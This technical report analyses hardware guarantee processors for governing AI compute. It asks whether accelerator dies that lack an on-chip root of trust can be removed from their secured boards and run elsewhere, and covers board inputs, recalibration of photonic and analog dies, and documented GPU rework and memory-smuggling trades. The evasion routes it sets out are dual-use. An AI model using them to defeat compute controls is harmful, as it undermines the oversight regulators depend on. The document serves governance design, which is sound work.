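# Binding AI accelerator dies without on-chip security to a guarantee processor on the board

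## Guarantee processors, enclosures and the problem of a removable die

A guarantee processor is a security chip that sits beside an AI accelerator, monitors the accelerator's work and can permit or block its use. The accelerator does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Researchers have proposed guarantee processors so that companies and states can prove they are following rules about AI, such as a limit on the computation used for a single model. In the usual design, both chips share a circuit board inside a secure enclosure, a sealed boundary that resists or reveals tampering.

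The accelerator is the valuable part, and it is separate from the guarantee processor. Someone could open the enclosure and move the accelerator to another board, leaving the guarantee processor behind. Leading data-center accelerators have their own security circuits, which a designer could use to stop the chip from working on the wrong board. Some analog, photonic and startup designs may have no such circuits. An accelerator without them will run on any board that supplies what it needs, so it would have to be tied to its guarantee processor some other way, if that is possible at all.

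### Dies, boards and roots of trust

A die is the piece of semiconductor, cut from a larger wafer, that does the computing. A bare die is fragile and its contacts are tiny, so the manufacturer mounts it in a package that protects it and spreads the contacts far enough apart to connect to a circuit board. Large accelerators often have their memory in the same package. The board supplies power and timing signals (the clock) and connects the accelerator to the rest of the server. "Removal and reuse" means taking a die off its board, in or out of its package, and running it on another board without the guarantee processor.

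Most complex chips need firmware, the low-level code that starts them up and manages them. A chip with secure boot runs a piece of firmware only after checking that it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The check relies on a root of trust, the circuits and secrets inside the chip that let it check its own firmware and prove its identity. The secrets usually include a key that the factory writes permanently into the die. The chip can also use that key for attestation, which means signing a statement about what it is and what software it is running. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, based its case for governing chips largely on such features. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or operating license were out of date.

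Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, already has much of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, secure boot, and attestation reports that software on the server's main processor can verify. Ansari also relays a warning from RAND, a research organization, that Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share hardware, and that they do not protect the GPU's own operation against physical attack. Some recent AMD chips go further and will not boot if someone removes a protection die bonded to the compute die, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026).

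An unsecured die is an accelerator die with no root of trust. Security for accelerators generally lags behind security for ordinary processors. Asmussen et al. (2026) argue that every processing unit in a device, including accelerators, needs to support trusted execution (running code in a protected area whose contents the chip can attest to), but observe that only some general-purpose processors do. This does not show how common unsecured dies are, because a die can lack trusted execution and still have secure boot, but it suggests that a governance scheme should not assume accelerator dies have their own security.

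### The flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for a guarantee processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple originated the concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it into an engineering sketch in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024). They called the security chip a secure processor; the name guarantee processor first appeared in the follow-up reports of April 2025.

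The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything it communicates with. Ideally, it can read the instructions sent to the accelerator, the data going in and out, snapshots of memory and usage figures. Petrie and colleagues concede that if an accelerator's design is secret or too complicated to check, nobody can fully trust what the accelerator reports about itself. The guarantee processor then relies on what it can observe directly, which is the traffic that passes through it and its own count of time.

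The guarantee processor can control the accelerator mainly by refusing to pass data or by throttling the accelerator's power. Throttling power is an example of gating, which means making the die's operation depend on a supply or signal that the guarantee processor controls. For controlling data, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favor an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. An interlock closer to the die has to handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring GPUs and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. They roughly estimate that encrypting just the traffic between neighboring GPUs would take about 3% of the GPU's computing power.

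Guarantee processors could, for example, limit the amount of computation used to train a model. Training a large model spreads the work over many accelerators, which keep exchanging intermediate results. Each guarantee processor counts the arithmetic operations behind a result and attaches the total as a signed receipt. The next one adds its own operations and passes the receipt along, so the finished model comes with a verifiable total. If the rule is a hard limit, the guarantee processor blocks any step that would exceed it. A group of governments or other parties could hold the power to change the rules, with each update needing signatures from a set number of them. A guarantee processor that had gone too long without an update (three months, say) could shut its accelerator off.

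Enforcement of this kind is optional. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview that accompanied the technical report, gives equal room to a version that only verifies, in which owners use the receipts to prove claims about their own workloads and no workload is blocked. To prove a negative claim, such as having trained no model above a threshold, a company might produce receipts for all its workloads and show that they add up to the full capacity of its data centers. A die moved to another board is a problem for this version too, because its work appears in no receipt and the total no longer covers everything the company can compute.

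The enclosure protects both chips and the wiring between them. Without it, an owner could tap the connections, feed the guarantee processor false readings or bypass it. A tamper-evident enclosure is designed to leave a trace that an inspector can find if someone opens it. A tamper-responsive enclosure is designed to react to being opened, such as by erasing keys or permanently disabling the die. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, the response system is self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne also discuss an intermediate option that uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or structure whose random manufacturing variations yield an identifier or key that is hard to copy. If the enclosure wall is the PUF, breaking the wall destroys the key.

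### Why a separate chip

The guarantee processor could be built into the accelerator die. As Petrie and Aarne note, this would resist tampering better than a separate chip, because signals that never leave the die are much harder to alter. The reasons for using a separate chip are trust and time.

Rival states have to believe that the guarantee processor contains no back door. Unlike an accelerator, whose design is huge and secret, a guarantee processor can be small and fairly slow, and its makers can publish the whole design without revealing anything about the accelerator. Outsiders could then compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and accepting the majority output, so that one corrupted supplier cannot fake a result.

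Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. If integration proves straightforward, retrofitted parts or changed firmware could be in use within 2 to 4 years. A separate chip can also serve many kinds of accelerator, since an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. They present this as a way to adapt quickly to new designs, including those the rest of the world has had little warning of.

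Novel designs are also the most likely to use unsecured dies. A guarantee processor that requires nothing from the accelerator can work with a die that has no security, but then nothing in the die depends on the guarantee processor. Every control in the flexHEG design that works on such a die acts from outside it, through the power it draws or the data it receives. If the die is moved to another board, someone else supplies both.

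### The warning of 2024

Petrie and colleagues list the advantages of a separate chip, but they also name one "major potential downside": someone could obtain unrestricted accelerators through tampering or interception in the supply chain. A footnote exempts accelerators that are cryptographically paired with a particular guarantee processor and cannot operate without it.

Pairing means linking a particular die to a particular board or guarantee processor. In the cryptographic form, the die would hold a key and run only after authenticating the right partner. That takes circuits on the die to store the key, check the proof of identity and stop the computation if the check fails, which together make up most of a root of trust. The exception therefore covers dies that already have on-chip security and future dies whose designers agree to add it, but not existing dies without it. The 2024 report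 leaves open how pairing should work, listing as questions for future research whether to merge the accelerator, the encryption hardware and the guarantee processor into one chip, and how to "pair" them securely if they stay separate.

The technical report of the following April describes the weakness more plainly but does not remove it. Petrie and Aarne write that retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator than integrated hardware. They add that printing the accelerator and guarantee processor on one die would make it harder to divert some of the parts before the two are attached. For retrofits, they suggest an enclosure that owners can also add afterwards. The die's lack of security does no harm as long as the enclosure keeps attackers out or disables the die in time. If it does neither, the attacker gets a working accelerator with no further obstacles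 inside it. There may still be obstacles outside it, such as missing firmware or calibration data (settings measured for each die to correct its manufacturing variations), and much depends on how strong those are.

### Three places to put the controls

There are alternatives to the separate chip. Ansari compares three architectures for measuring and limiting an accelerator's computation, and rates them all as still needing research and development.

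One design, from Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), scatters thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator die. Each block independently checks that the chip has current authorization and halts a piece of essential logic if it does not. Ansari assumes fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker has to defeat the blocks one after another. But the blocks are exposed, with no hardened boundary around them, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defenses against voltage glitches and against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use.

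The flexHEG design puts everything into one guarantee processor inside one enclosure. Ansari finds this easier to harden, because the whole defensive budget goes into a single perimeter, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has established how much performance an accelerator loses when another chip handles all its traffic. The cheapest of the three options reuses the performance counters that accelerators already have. The H100's counters track several quantities, including arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. They were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent. The paper recommends counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification.

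That ranking weighs cost against resistance to attack in place. The three options rank differently when the die is removed and reused. The scattered blocks travel with the die and still require authorization wherever it is used. The counters travel with it too, but their counts are of little use on a board where the new owner controls the firmware that reads them. The guarantee processor stays behind. An unsecured die has no security blocks by definition, and if it has counters, nothing on the die can authenticate their readings. The enclosed guarantee processor is therefore the only option available for such a die, even though removing the die defeats it.

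### Covert and overt adversaries

How much this matters depends on who the owner is and what they want. Security researchers call anyone who tries to get around a mechanism an "adversary", a term that, as CNAS points out, can include a company evading regulations as well as a hostile state. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if detection is unlikely, while an overt adversary breaks them openly.

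Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, which have to keep their conspiracies small for fear of whistleblowers. They note, however, that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify its cars to cheat emissions tests. If inspectors check accelerators at random, a company can tamper only in ways that are hard to detect, or with a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. A state that wants to appear to honor a treaty is also covert, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the work. A state openly breaking the treaty might use thousands, and could set up a production line to disable the accelerators' guarantee hardware.

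Tamper evidence is meant to deter a covert adversary, who would struggle to explain an opened enclosure with a missing die to an inspector, especially if there were several hundred of them. An overt adversary does not mind leaving evidence, so the only effective measures against one are those that stop the die from working elsewhere.

The number of devices an attacker must compromise also depends on their purpose. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one device, while escaping limits on use might require modifying thousands or millions. One successful break is enough to steal a model, because the stolen model can be copied indefinitely, but each removed die provides only one die's worth of computing power. In two 2024 training runs that Petrie and Aarne describe, Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3, and the Chinese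 company DeepSeek used 2,048 of a restricted variant for 56 days to train V3. Someone who only wanted to run a finished model in secret would need far fewer chips.

These numbers are the main reason for optimism about imperfectly secure hardware. Petrie and Aarne ask only that getting around the rules cost most actors more than they gain. Ansari similarly argues that even the strongest opponents, states with semiconductor laboratories, can edit a chip's circuits or probe it for secrets, but that doing so to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. That argument applies to attacks on security circuits inside the die. An unsecured die has none, so its owner needs no laboratory, and the cost per accelerator is only that of opening the enclosure without destroying the die, removing the die from its board, and building another board that can run it.

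## What an accelerator die without a root of trust needs from its board

How hard that other board is to build depends on what it must supply to the die, which depends on how the die computes. Running a neural network is mostly multiplying matrices of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) by vectors of inputs. Digital accelerators do this with logic circuits, analog in-memory chips with electric currents, and photonic chips with light.

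### Three ways to multiply a matrix

An analog in-memory chip multiplies inside the memory that holds the weights. The memory cells form a grid, and each cell's conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a weight. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. A cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents of all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. If row i has voltage Vᵢ and the cell where it meets column j has conductance Gᵢⱼ, the current from column j is

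Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

Each column produces one entry of the product, and all the columns work at once. Digital-to-analog converters turn the input numbers into voltages or timed pulses, and analog-to-digital converters turn the resulting currents back into numbers.

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, describe HERMES, an IBM research chip with 64 grids of 256 by 256 weights. Its 4.2 million weights are stored in phase-change memory, which keeps its contents without power. To write a weight, the chip reads the cell, compares it with the target and applies another pulse, repeating until the cell is close enough. The circuits that generate the pulses and the converters are all on the die. Such memory has limited endurance, as Büchel, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) note in *Kernel Approximation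 using Analog In-Memory Computing*, which is partly why chips of this kind are better suited to running finished models than to training them.

The basic element of a photonic mesh is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits light between two paths, delays the light in one relative to the other and recombines them. A tiny heater usually sets this delay, or phase, which determines how the light divides between two outputs. A mesh with N inputs and N outputs can perform any N-by-N transformation that redistributes light without losing any, so the list of phases in effect specifies the matrix that the mesh applies. Engineers can build other matrices from two such meshes with a column of attenuators between them.

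Some photonic chips instead hold each weight as the transparency of a small modulator. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026), Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues built one with nine inputs and three outputs. Light passes through its modulators and adds up at photodetectors. Two companies have built much larger processors. In *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, describe that company's 64-by-64 processor, PACE, and Lightmatter's Envise, which has four 128-by-128 cores. A review, *Integrated photonic computing* (2026), groups both with the Mach–Zehnder processors, although Liu and colleagues explain that PACE keeps its interfering paths short, which makes it easier to calibrate and less sensitive to temperature.

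Digital chips from startups work much like GPUs. Their weights are ordinary numbers in memory, and any working copy of the die gives the same answers. FuriosaAI's RNGD has 48 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Tenstorrent's Blackhole has up to 32 gigabytes of memory per chip and 16 processor cores that can run Linux. These chips need little or no calibration from their owners, but they need firmware.

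### What manufacturers disclose about security

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some governance mechanisms might need only new firmware or drivers, because they could build on secure boot or trusted execution. Chips from startups vary a good deal in whether they offer either feature.

The RNGD die apparently has a root of trust. FuriosaAI lists "Secure Boot with Root of Trust" among RNGD's specifications, but these cover the whole card, so they don't establish that the root of trust is on the die, though one usually is. For the server that holds up to eight of these cards, FuriosaAI's *Introducing Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* lists secure boot, a trusted platform module (usually a separate security chip) and attestation of the server's management controller. These protect the server and would stay behind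 if someone removed an accelerator.

Blackhole is harder to classify. Tenstorrent releases the card's firmware as open source, and OSRTOS's *Tenstorrent System Firmware*, a third-party summary, mentions secure updates through MCUboot, a bootloader that can check signatures. But a bootloader in rewritable memory is not a root of trust unless something permanent on the die checks it first, and it is unclear whether Blackhole has such a check.

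Neurophos, a photonic startup, plans to include a root of trust, secure boot, attestation, one-time programmable fuses for keys, and signed updates that nobody can roll back to an older version, according to its job notice for a *Principal Platform Security Architect* (2026). An outside supplier is to provide the root-of-trust subsystem. The notice gives a commercial reason: "Hyperscale customers will not deploy an accelerator they cannot verify." The planned security belongs to the electronic chip and the surrounding system, so the optical part could still have none of its own.

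The public material on the other analog and photonic products describes no security features. The product page for Mythic's M1, an analog chip that stores up to 80 million weights in flash memory, mentions no secure boot, device keys or encryption. Neither does Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up*, which covers the successor due in 2027. EnCharge AI's *EN100* page recommends its workstation card for "secure and sovereign multi-user environments" but names no security features. Neither Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, which presents the company's photonic processor, nor Liu and colleagues' account of PACE discusses security.

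Product pages leave out a great deal, so none of this is evidence that the chips lack protection. A startup can also buy a root of trust instead of designing one. A security document from the testing company atsec describes one that chip designers can build into their own chips, the RT-660, and lists AI accelerators among its uses. Graphcore, another accelerator startup, developed extensions for confidential computing. Still, *sNPU*, a 2024 paper by Feng, Feng and colleagues, called hardware security for neural accelerators an emerging topic. A company selling to large data centers probably has more reason to add hardware security than one selling cards for cameras and laptops.

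Most of the products with no published security features are also much slower than leading AI chips. Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, is rated at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that assumes many of the weights are zero. Lightmatter's processor reaches 65.5 trillion, so matching the H200's rating would take about 60 of them, and Mythic's M1 reaches 25 trillion. EnCharge AI advertises about 1,000 trillion for its workstation card, but the card's memory delivers 272 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of the H100's rate. A few thousand stolen M1 chips would not be enough to train a frontier model. Later designs would be a concern if they became competitive before their makers added security.

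### The argument from identical inputs

The case for thinking that an unsecured die will work on any suitable board goes as follows.

1. A die interacts with the rest of the world only through its electrical contacts, its optical ports if it has any, and physical conditions such as temperature. Call all of this its input, u.
2. Its output, y, depends only on the input it has received and on its physical state, s. The state includes the circuits, their manufacturing variations and whatever the die's memory contains. Apart from noise, y = F(s, u).
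3. The board affects the output only through u. Nothing in F stands for which board it is.
4. Moving the die to another board without damaging it leaves s as it was.
5. So if the other board supplies the same u, the die performs the same computation.

These steps also apply to a die with a root of trust, which likewise responds only to its inputs and its state. But designers can make such a die require inputs that the wrong board cannot produce. For example, the die can send out a new random number at every start and run only if it receives that number back, signed with a key that only the original guarantee processor has. Another board can supply the right voltages and clock but cannot compute the signature. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange would not work, because the number has changed.

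Secure boot alone does not tie a die to a particular partner. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, about its automotive platform, describes chips that check calibration data as well as firmware. These checks establish who made the files, and a signed file is equally valid on every board. A new owner who took the die could also copy the manufacturer's firmware, and it would pass. Secure boot does prevent the new owner from changing that firmware, so the die is tied to its partner if the firmware requires proof that the partner is present. Without that requirement, the die may run elsewhere.

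An unsecured die has no such check, so cryptography doesn't prevent a new board from supplying the inputs the die needs. An input can still be hard to supply because it is secret, must be very precise or costs too much. The new board doesn't have to reproduce the old one's signals exactly, because the new owner wants useful computation, probably of a different model, and any inputs that produce it are enough.

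Removing the die from its board frees it from controls that act on u, such as gating power or withholding firmware, but does not undo a change to s, such as a blown fuse or a destroyed circuit.

### The inputs one by one

The strength of step 5 depends on whether someone other than the original manufacturer can supply each input.

| Input | Dies that need it | Generic or specific to one die | Can a third party supply it? |
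|---|---|---|---|
| Power and bias voltages | All | Mostly generic; analog and photonic dies may need individual fine adjustment | Yes, with ordinary power supplies and converters |
| Clock | Digital dies and the digital parts of analog ones; a photonic die's converters need one too | Generic | Yes |
| Reset and startup sequence | Dies with digital logic | Same for every die of a design | Yes, once they know the sequence |
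| Laser light | Photonic | Wavelength generic; best power per channel depends on the die and its fiber attachment | Yes, largely with telecommunications parts |
| Converters | Analog and photonic, unless they are on the die | Generic, apart from calibration | Yes for separate parts; very hard if they are in a custom control die |
| Memory | Most digital dies and some analog ones | Generic | Yes; memory in the package moves with the die |
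| Firmware | Dies with programmable controllers | Same for every die of a design | Yes if it is open source; otherwise they must copy or rewrite it |
| Calibration data | Analog and photonic | Specific to one die, and may change with age | Often, by measuring the die again |
| Weights | All | The model is generic; the exact analog settings may be specific to one die | Yes, if they have a model |
| Host computer | All | Generic | Yes, though they may have to write the driver |

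Many of these entries match existing boards. Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole PCIe Boards* describes how Tenstorrent splits management of its card between two controllers. One, on the accelerator die, adjusts voltage and frequency. The other, a mass-market STM32 microcontroller on the board, controls the die's reset, the fans and the power limits.

The board that Büchel and colleagues used for HERMES provides a socket, cooling, power, and reference voltages and currents. A field-programmable gate array (a chip whose logic users can configure) controls the die. Le Gallo and colleagues report that the HERMES die receives its high-frequency clock signals at its center and distributes them from there.

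Photonic dies need the most supporting hardware, but Meyer and colleagues assembled most of it from commercial parts. An off-the-shelf evaluation board generates the input signals and digitizes the results. Separate converters set the weights with control voltages between −10 and 10 volts, and separate amplifiers boost the photodetector currents. The light comes from a packaged source of about 11 milliwatts that produces many evenly spaced wavelengths, and passes through a splitter, optical amplifiers and a telecommunications filter. A host computer connects over Ethernet, and everything fits in a standard rack unit. The system is much too weak to worry a regulator, with a projected 27 billion multiplications a second at a small fraction of the H200's energy efficiency. The team also knew what each of the chip's contacts did, which someone with another company's die might not know.

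### Inputs that are hard to observe or rebuild

An undocumented interface is a weak obstacle to someone who wants thousands of dies, because the startup sequence, the command format and the meaning of each contact are the same for every die of a design and have to be worked out only once. Encryption cannot hide these details at the die's contacts, because a die without a key can use only unencrypted signals. Feng and colleagues observe that even in accelerators that encrypt their external memory, the data inside the accelerator remain unencrypted. The enclosure can stop an owner from watching the signals while the die is in place, but not from experimenting with the die after removing it.

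Connections between dies in the same package are much harder to imitate. In PACE, the electronic control chip sits within micrometers of the optical parts it drives. Lightmatter puts six chips in a package, with 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components, and dedicated circuits actively stabilize each of those components. Replacing the control dies would be a major chip-design project. Mythic's next product similarly uses an analog die for matrix arithmetic and a digital die for control.

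Someone who wanted to reuse such a product would therefore take the whole package and look for a board to run it. A root of trust then matters more on the control die than on the analog or photonic die. If the control die drives the optics only when the right partner is present, an optical die with no security is fairly well protected, since the thief would have to replace a custom chip. If neither die checks for the partner, the argument from identical inputs applies to the package as it does to a single die.

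### Data unique to one die

Locking a die by withholding its calibration data has a weakness: the data are measurements of the die, and an attacker who takes the die could repeat them. The attacker would have to do this for each die, because the data differ from die to die and cannot be worked out once for a whole design.

Elmas, Litvin and Nötzel (2026), in *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes*, put this to a practical test, though not with security in mind. They had an eight-channel photonic processor, with 28 interferometers, and the manufacturer's factory calibration for it. They ignored the factory data, started from random settings and calibrated the chip using only measurements of how much light came out. Suppose beams of amplitude A and B enter an interferometer whose own phase is θ. If the relative phase of the two beams varies evenly over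 a full cycle, the standard deviation of the output power is

σ = (AB/√2) |sin θ|

The fluctuation vanishes at exactly the settings where the interferometer passes the beams without mixing them, so the correct settings are those with the least fluctuation. Finding them doesn't require knowing A, B or the phases the test applies, because these affect the height of the curve but not the position of its minima. In practice, five random test settings per interferometer were enough.

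The team then programmed a transformation on four of the channels and compared the two calibrations. Their own gave more even outputs that were also more stable over time. Withholding the factory data would have delayed these owners only by the time it takes to run an automatic procedure.

Measuring only brightness does not directly reveal the phase of the outgoing light, which matters if that light goes on to interfere with other light. *Unveiling gauge-invariant on-chip phases from light intensity* (2026) describes experiments on a 12-channel mesh in which two ways of programming the chip produced equally accurate brightness but phase fidelities of 0.690 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. A model of the chip fitted to power measurements alone predicted both figures, so the phase information could be recovered with no optical equipment beyond the chip.

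Both experiments used small chips whose control voltages and outputs were accessible. A 128-channel mesh in the layout that Elmas and colleagues used would have 8,128 interferometers. They calculate that, with a whole layer calibrated at once, the number of measurement rounds for the interferometers would grow only in proportion to the number of channels, but they demonstrated the method on eight channels. In a product like Lightmatter's, the control dies supply the voltages, so recalibration would depend on what those dies allow.

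Analog memory chips seem to offer even less of a lock. HERMES needs its converters calibrated only once for all networks, and the chip stores the corrections itself. The write-and-check loop compensates for differences between memory cells during writing. The model also doesn't have to suit one particular die. Meyer and colleagues prepared their networks for a general level of noise rather than the characteristics of a single chip, so that the networks could move between devices.

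Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, show how much accuracy such preparation can recover. They simulated arrays of resistive memory with low-precision converters, one day after programming, and found that an image-recognition model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. They raised it to 82.9% without retraining by rewriting the same calculation in a form less sensitive to the hardware's errors, which required calibrating only a few shared settings per array. Someone with a removed die would face much the same problem as a legitimate customer, so research meant for customers could also help them.

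Calibration also goes out of date because the conductances in resistive memory drift as the cells relax. *VeRA+* (2026) proposes compensating with small sets of correction factors, adding a new set when the drift begins to affect accuracy. A stolen calibration file would therefore become less useful over time, but so would the legitimate owner's, so a manufacturer has to let customers recalibrate in the field or do it for them.

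Variations between dies can also identify each die. *LightIN*, a paper on a photonic chip with 40 programmable units, demonstrates physically unclonable functions made from the chip's optics. Such a fingerprint lets someone recognize the die, but it can prevent the die's use only if a circuit that the new owner cannot leave out checks the fingerprint and can block the computation.

### Damage to the die

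Step 4 of the argument assumes that the die survives the move unchanged. If heat or force breaks a connection or cracks the silicon, the state s changes and identical inputs no longer give identical outputs. Losing the stored weights is a lesser problem, though they are valuable if the model is secret. The hardware can still compute without them, and on HERMES the circuits for programming new weights are on the die.

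Minor damage may only reduce accuracy, since analog chips already have to tolerate defects. On the HERMES chip that Le Gallo and colleagues tested, one of the 64 cores had about 1.6% of its cells outside the target range, and the other cores had less than 1%. Optical connections are more delicate. When Meyer and colleagues glued optical fibers to their chip, the bond added about 1.5 decibels of loss, which cut the transmitted light by roughly 30%, and shifted the best wavelength. They corrected for both in calibration. A new owner who had to reattach the fibers would need to repeat that calibration for every die, and a die whose optical ports broke during removal would be worthless on any board.

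## How practical it is to remove a die and use it again

Factories and repair shops in China routinely move GPUs from one circuit board to another. They take off the whole package, with the die inside, and solder it to a different board. Getting a die out of a package that it shares with other dies is harder, and workshops that try it break many of the dies. A photonic die may also have optical fibers attached, a difficulty these businesses don't face.

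### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

In 2023, US export rules barred Nvidia from shipping its leading AI chips and the RTX 4090, its best gaming card at the time, to China. Gaming cards can run AI models, but their bulky coolers make it awkward to fit several in a server. That November, a visitor to a Chinese factory described workers removing the GPUs and memory chips from RTX 4090 cards and mounting them on new boards with slimmer coolers (Tom's Hardware, *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*). One factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards that December (Tom's Hardware, *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*).

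The new boards soon became products themselves. One for the RTX 4090, with a cooler and most components already in place, sells for about $142, according to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*. In Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*, a reviewer who took apart a converted card with twice the usual memory thought its non-standard board was well designed.

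By 2025 factories were doing the same with the next model, the RTX 5090. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* describes a video of a production line where machines do almost everything, including moving the chips from the old boards to the new ones. The company tests every card before and after. Khan guesses from the footage that it has "probably" converted thousands. In October 2026, Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarized a news report with a much higher estimate of thousands of cards a day. That estimate also relies on leaked video, so the size of the trade is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Three years of footage, teardowns and boards for sale leave little doubt that the trade exists.

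Any security these GPUs contain does not tie them to their original boards, so in that respect they are a fair stand-in for an unsecured die. The comparison is poor for physical access, because the original cards were not sealed in an enclosure. The factories bought them openly or through smugglers and had plenty of time to take them apart.

### Repairing GPUs that Nvidia cannot service

The accelerators that most concern governance proposals, such as the H100, support a smaller trade. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so independent shops do it. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, reports about a dozen such firms and describes two in Shenzhen. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each, and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. The other can repair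 up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

These figures count repairs, many of which leave the GPU in place. The firms also fix fans, run software tests and diagnose faults in boards and memory. But the hardware news site GamersNexus visited the shops for its investigation *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and found technicians at some of them salvaging valuable chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs for reuse.

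An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without the company's support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has commercial and political reasons to say so, and customers who pay up to $2,800 for a repair evidently disagree. The repair trade gives only a rough idea of how many data-center GPUs someone could move to new boards, but if the larger repair firm did nothing else, it would need about four months to move as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

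### Memory from decoy packages

In a third trade, workshops take packages apart. High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks of thin dies, which the manufacturer mounts beside the compute die in the accelerator's package. US rules announced in December 2024 restrict exports of these stacks to China. But if a package's main function is processing, whether the rules restrict it depends on its processor's performance, regardless of the memory inside.

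Patel, Nishball and Xie of the research company SemiAnalysis reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (April 2025) that a distributor was supplying Samsung high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company. According to their report, Faraday had the memory packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped to China for buyers to recover. The analysts believed that the packages used deliberately weak solder so that the memory would come off easily. Faraday denied breaking export rules, and its president told the *Taipei Times*, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

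The number of stacks shipped this way is unknown but was probably a small part of China's supply. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China had obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, which leaves about 1.6 million for all other suppliers and routes. They believed that the Faraday shipments had stopped, since the companies' revenues had returned to normal. In February 2026, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* repeated this judgment but warned that the incentive to smuggle remained high.

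By November the practice had resumed, or had never stopped. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) summarizes The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which describes a smuggler who runs a chip-design firm. The firm's processors are too weak for any data center to want. Packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops there recover the memory and throw the processors away. A broker in Shenzhen said that a memory stack now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

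Many HBM stacks crack or warp in the process. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* cites a Korean newspaper's report that failure rates are high, and says the profit margins are large enough that those involved accept the losses. It also notes that the story relies heavily on anonymous dealers, who didn't provide shipment volumes or failure rates. Still, if the dealers are telling the truth, Faraday's president was wrong about what is possible.

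### How many dies survive

None of these accounts gives a measured success rate, so the share of dies that survive removal has to be inferred from what the businesses can afford.

The share of packaged GPUs that still work after being taken off a board is probably high. A factory that ruined a third of its GPUs would have to charge 50% more for each of the others just to recover what it paid for them all, and RTX 5090 cards are expensive. Fox and Lion put the starting price of versions from Nvidia's partner companies at $8,500 in October 2026. Heavy losses are also hard to reconcile with automated lines and years of repeat business. The sale prices of converted cards would be a better test, but they are unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes a card with three times the original memory, offered for less than $4,000,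 about 65% of the cost of an unmodified one. The listing does not establish that the card worked or even existed.

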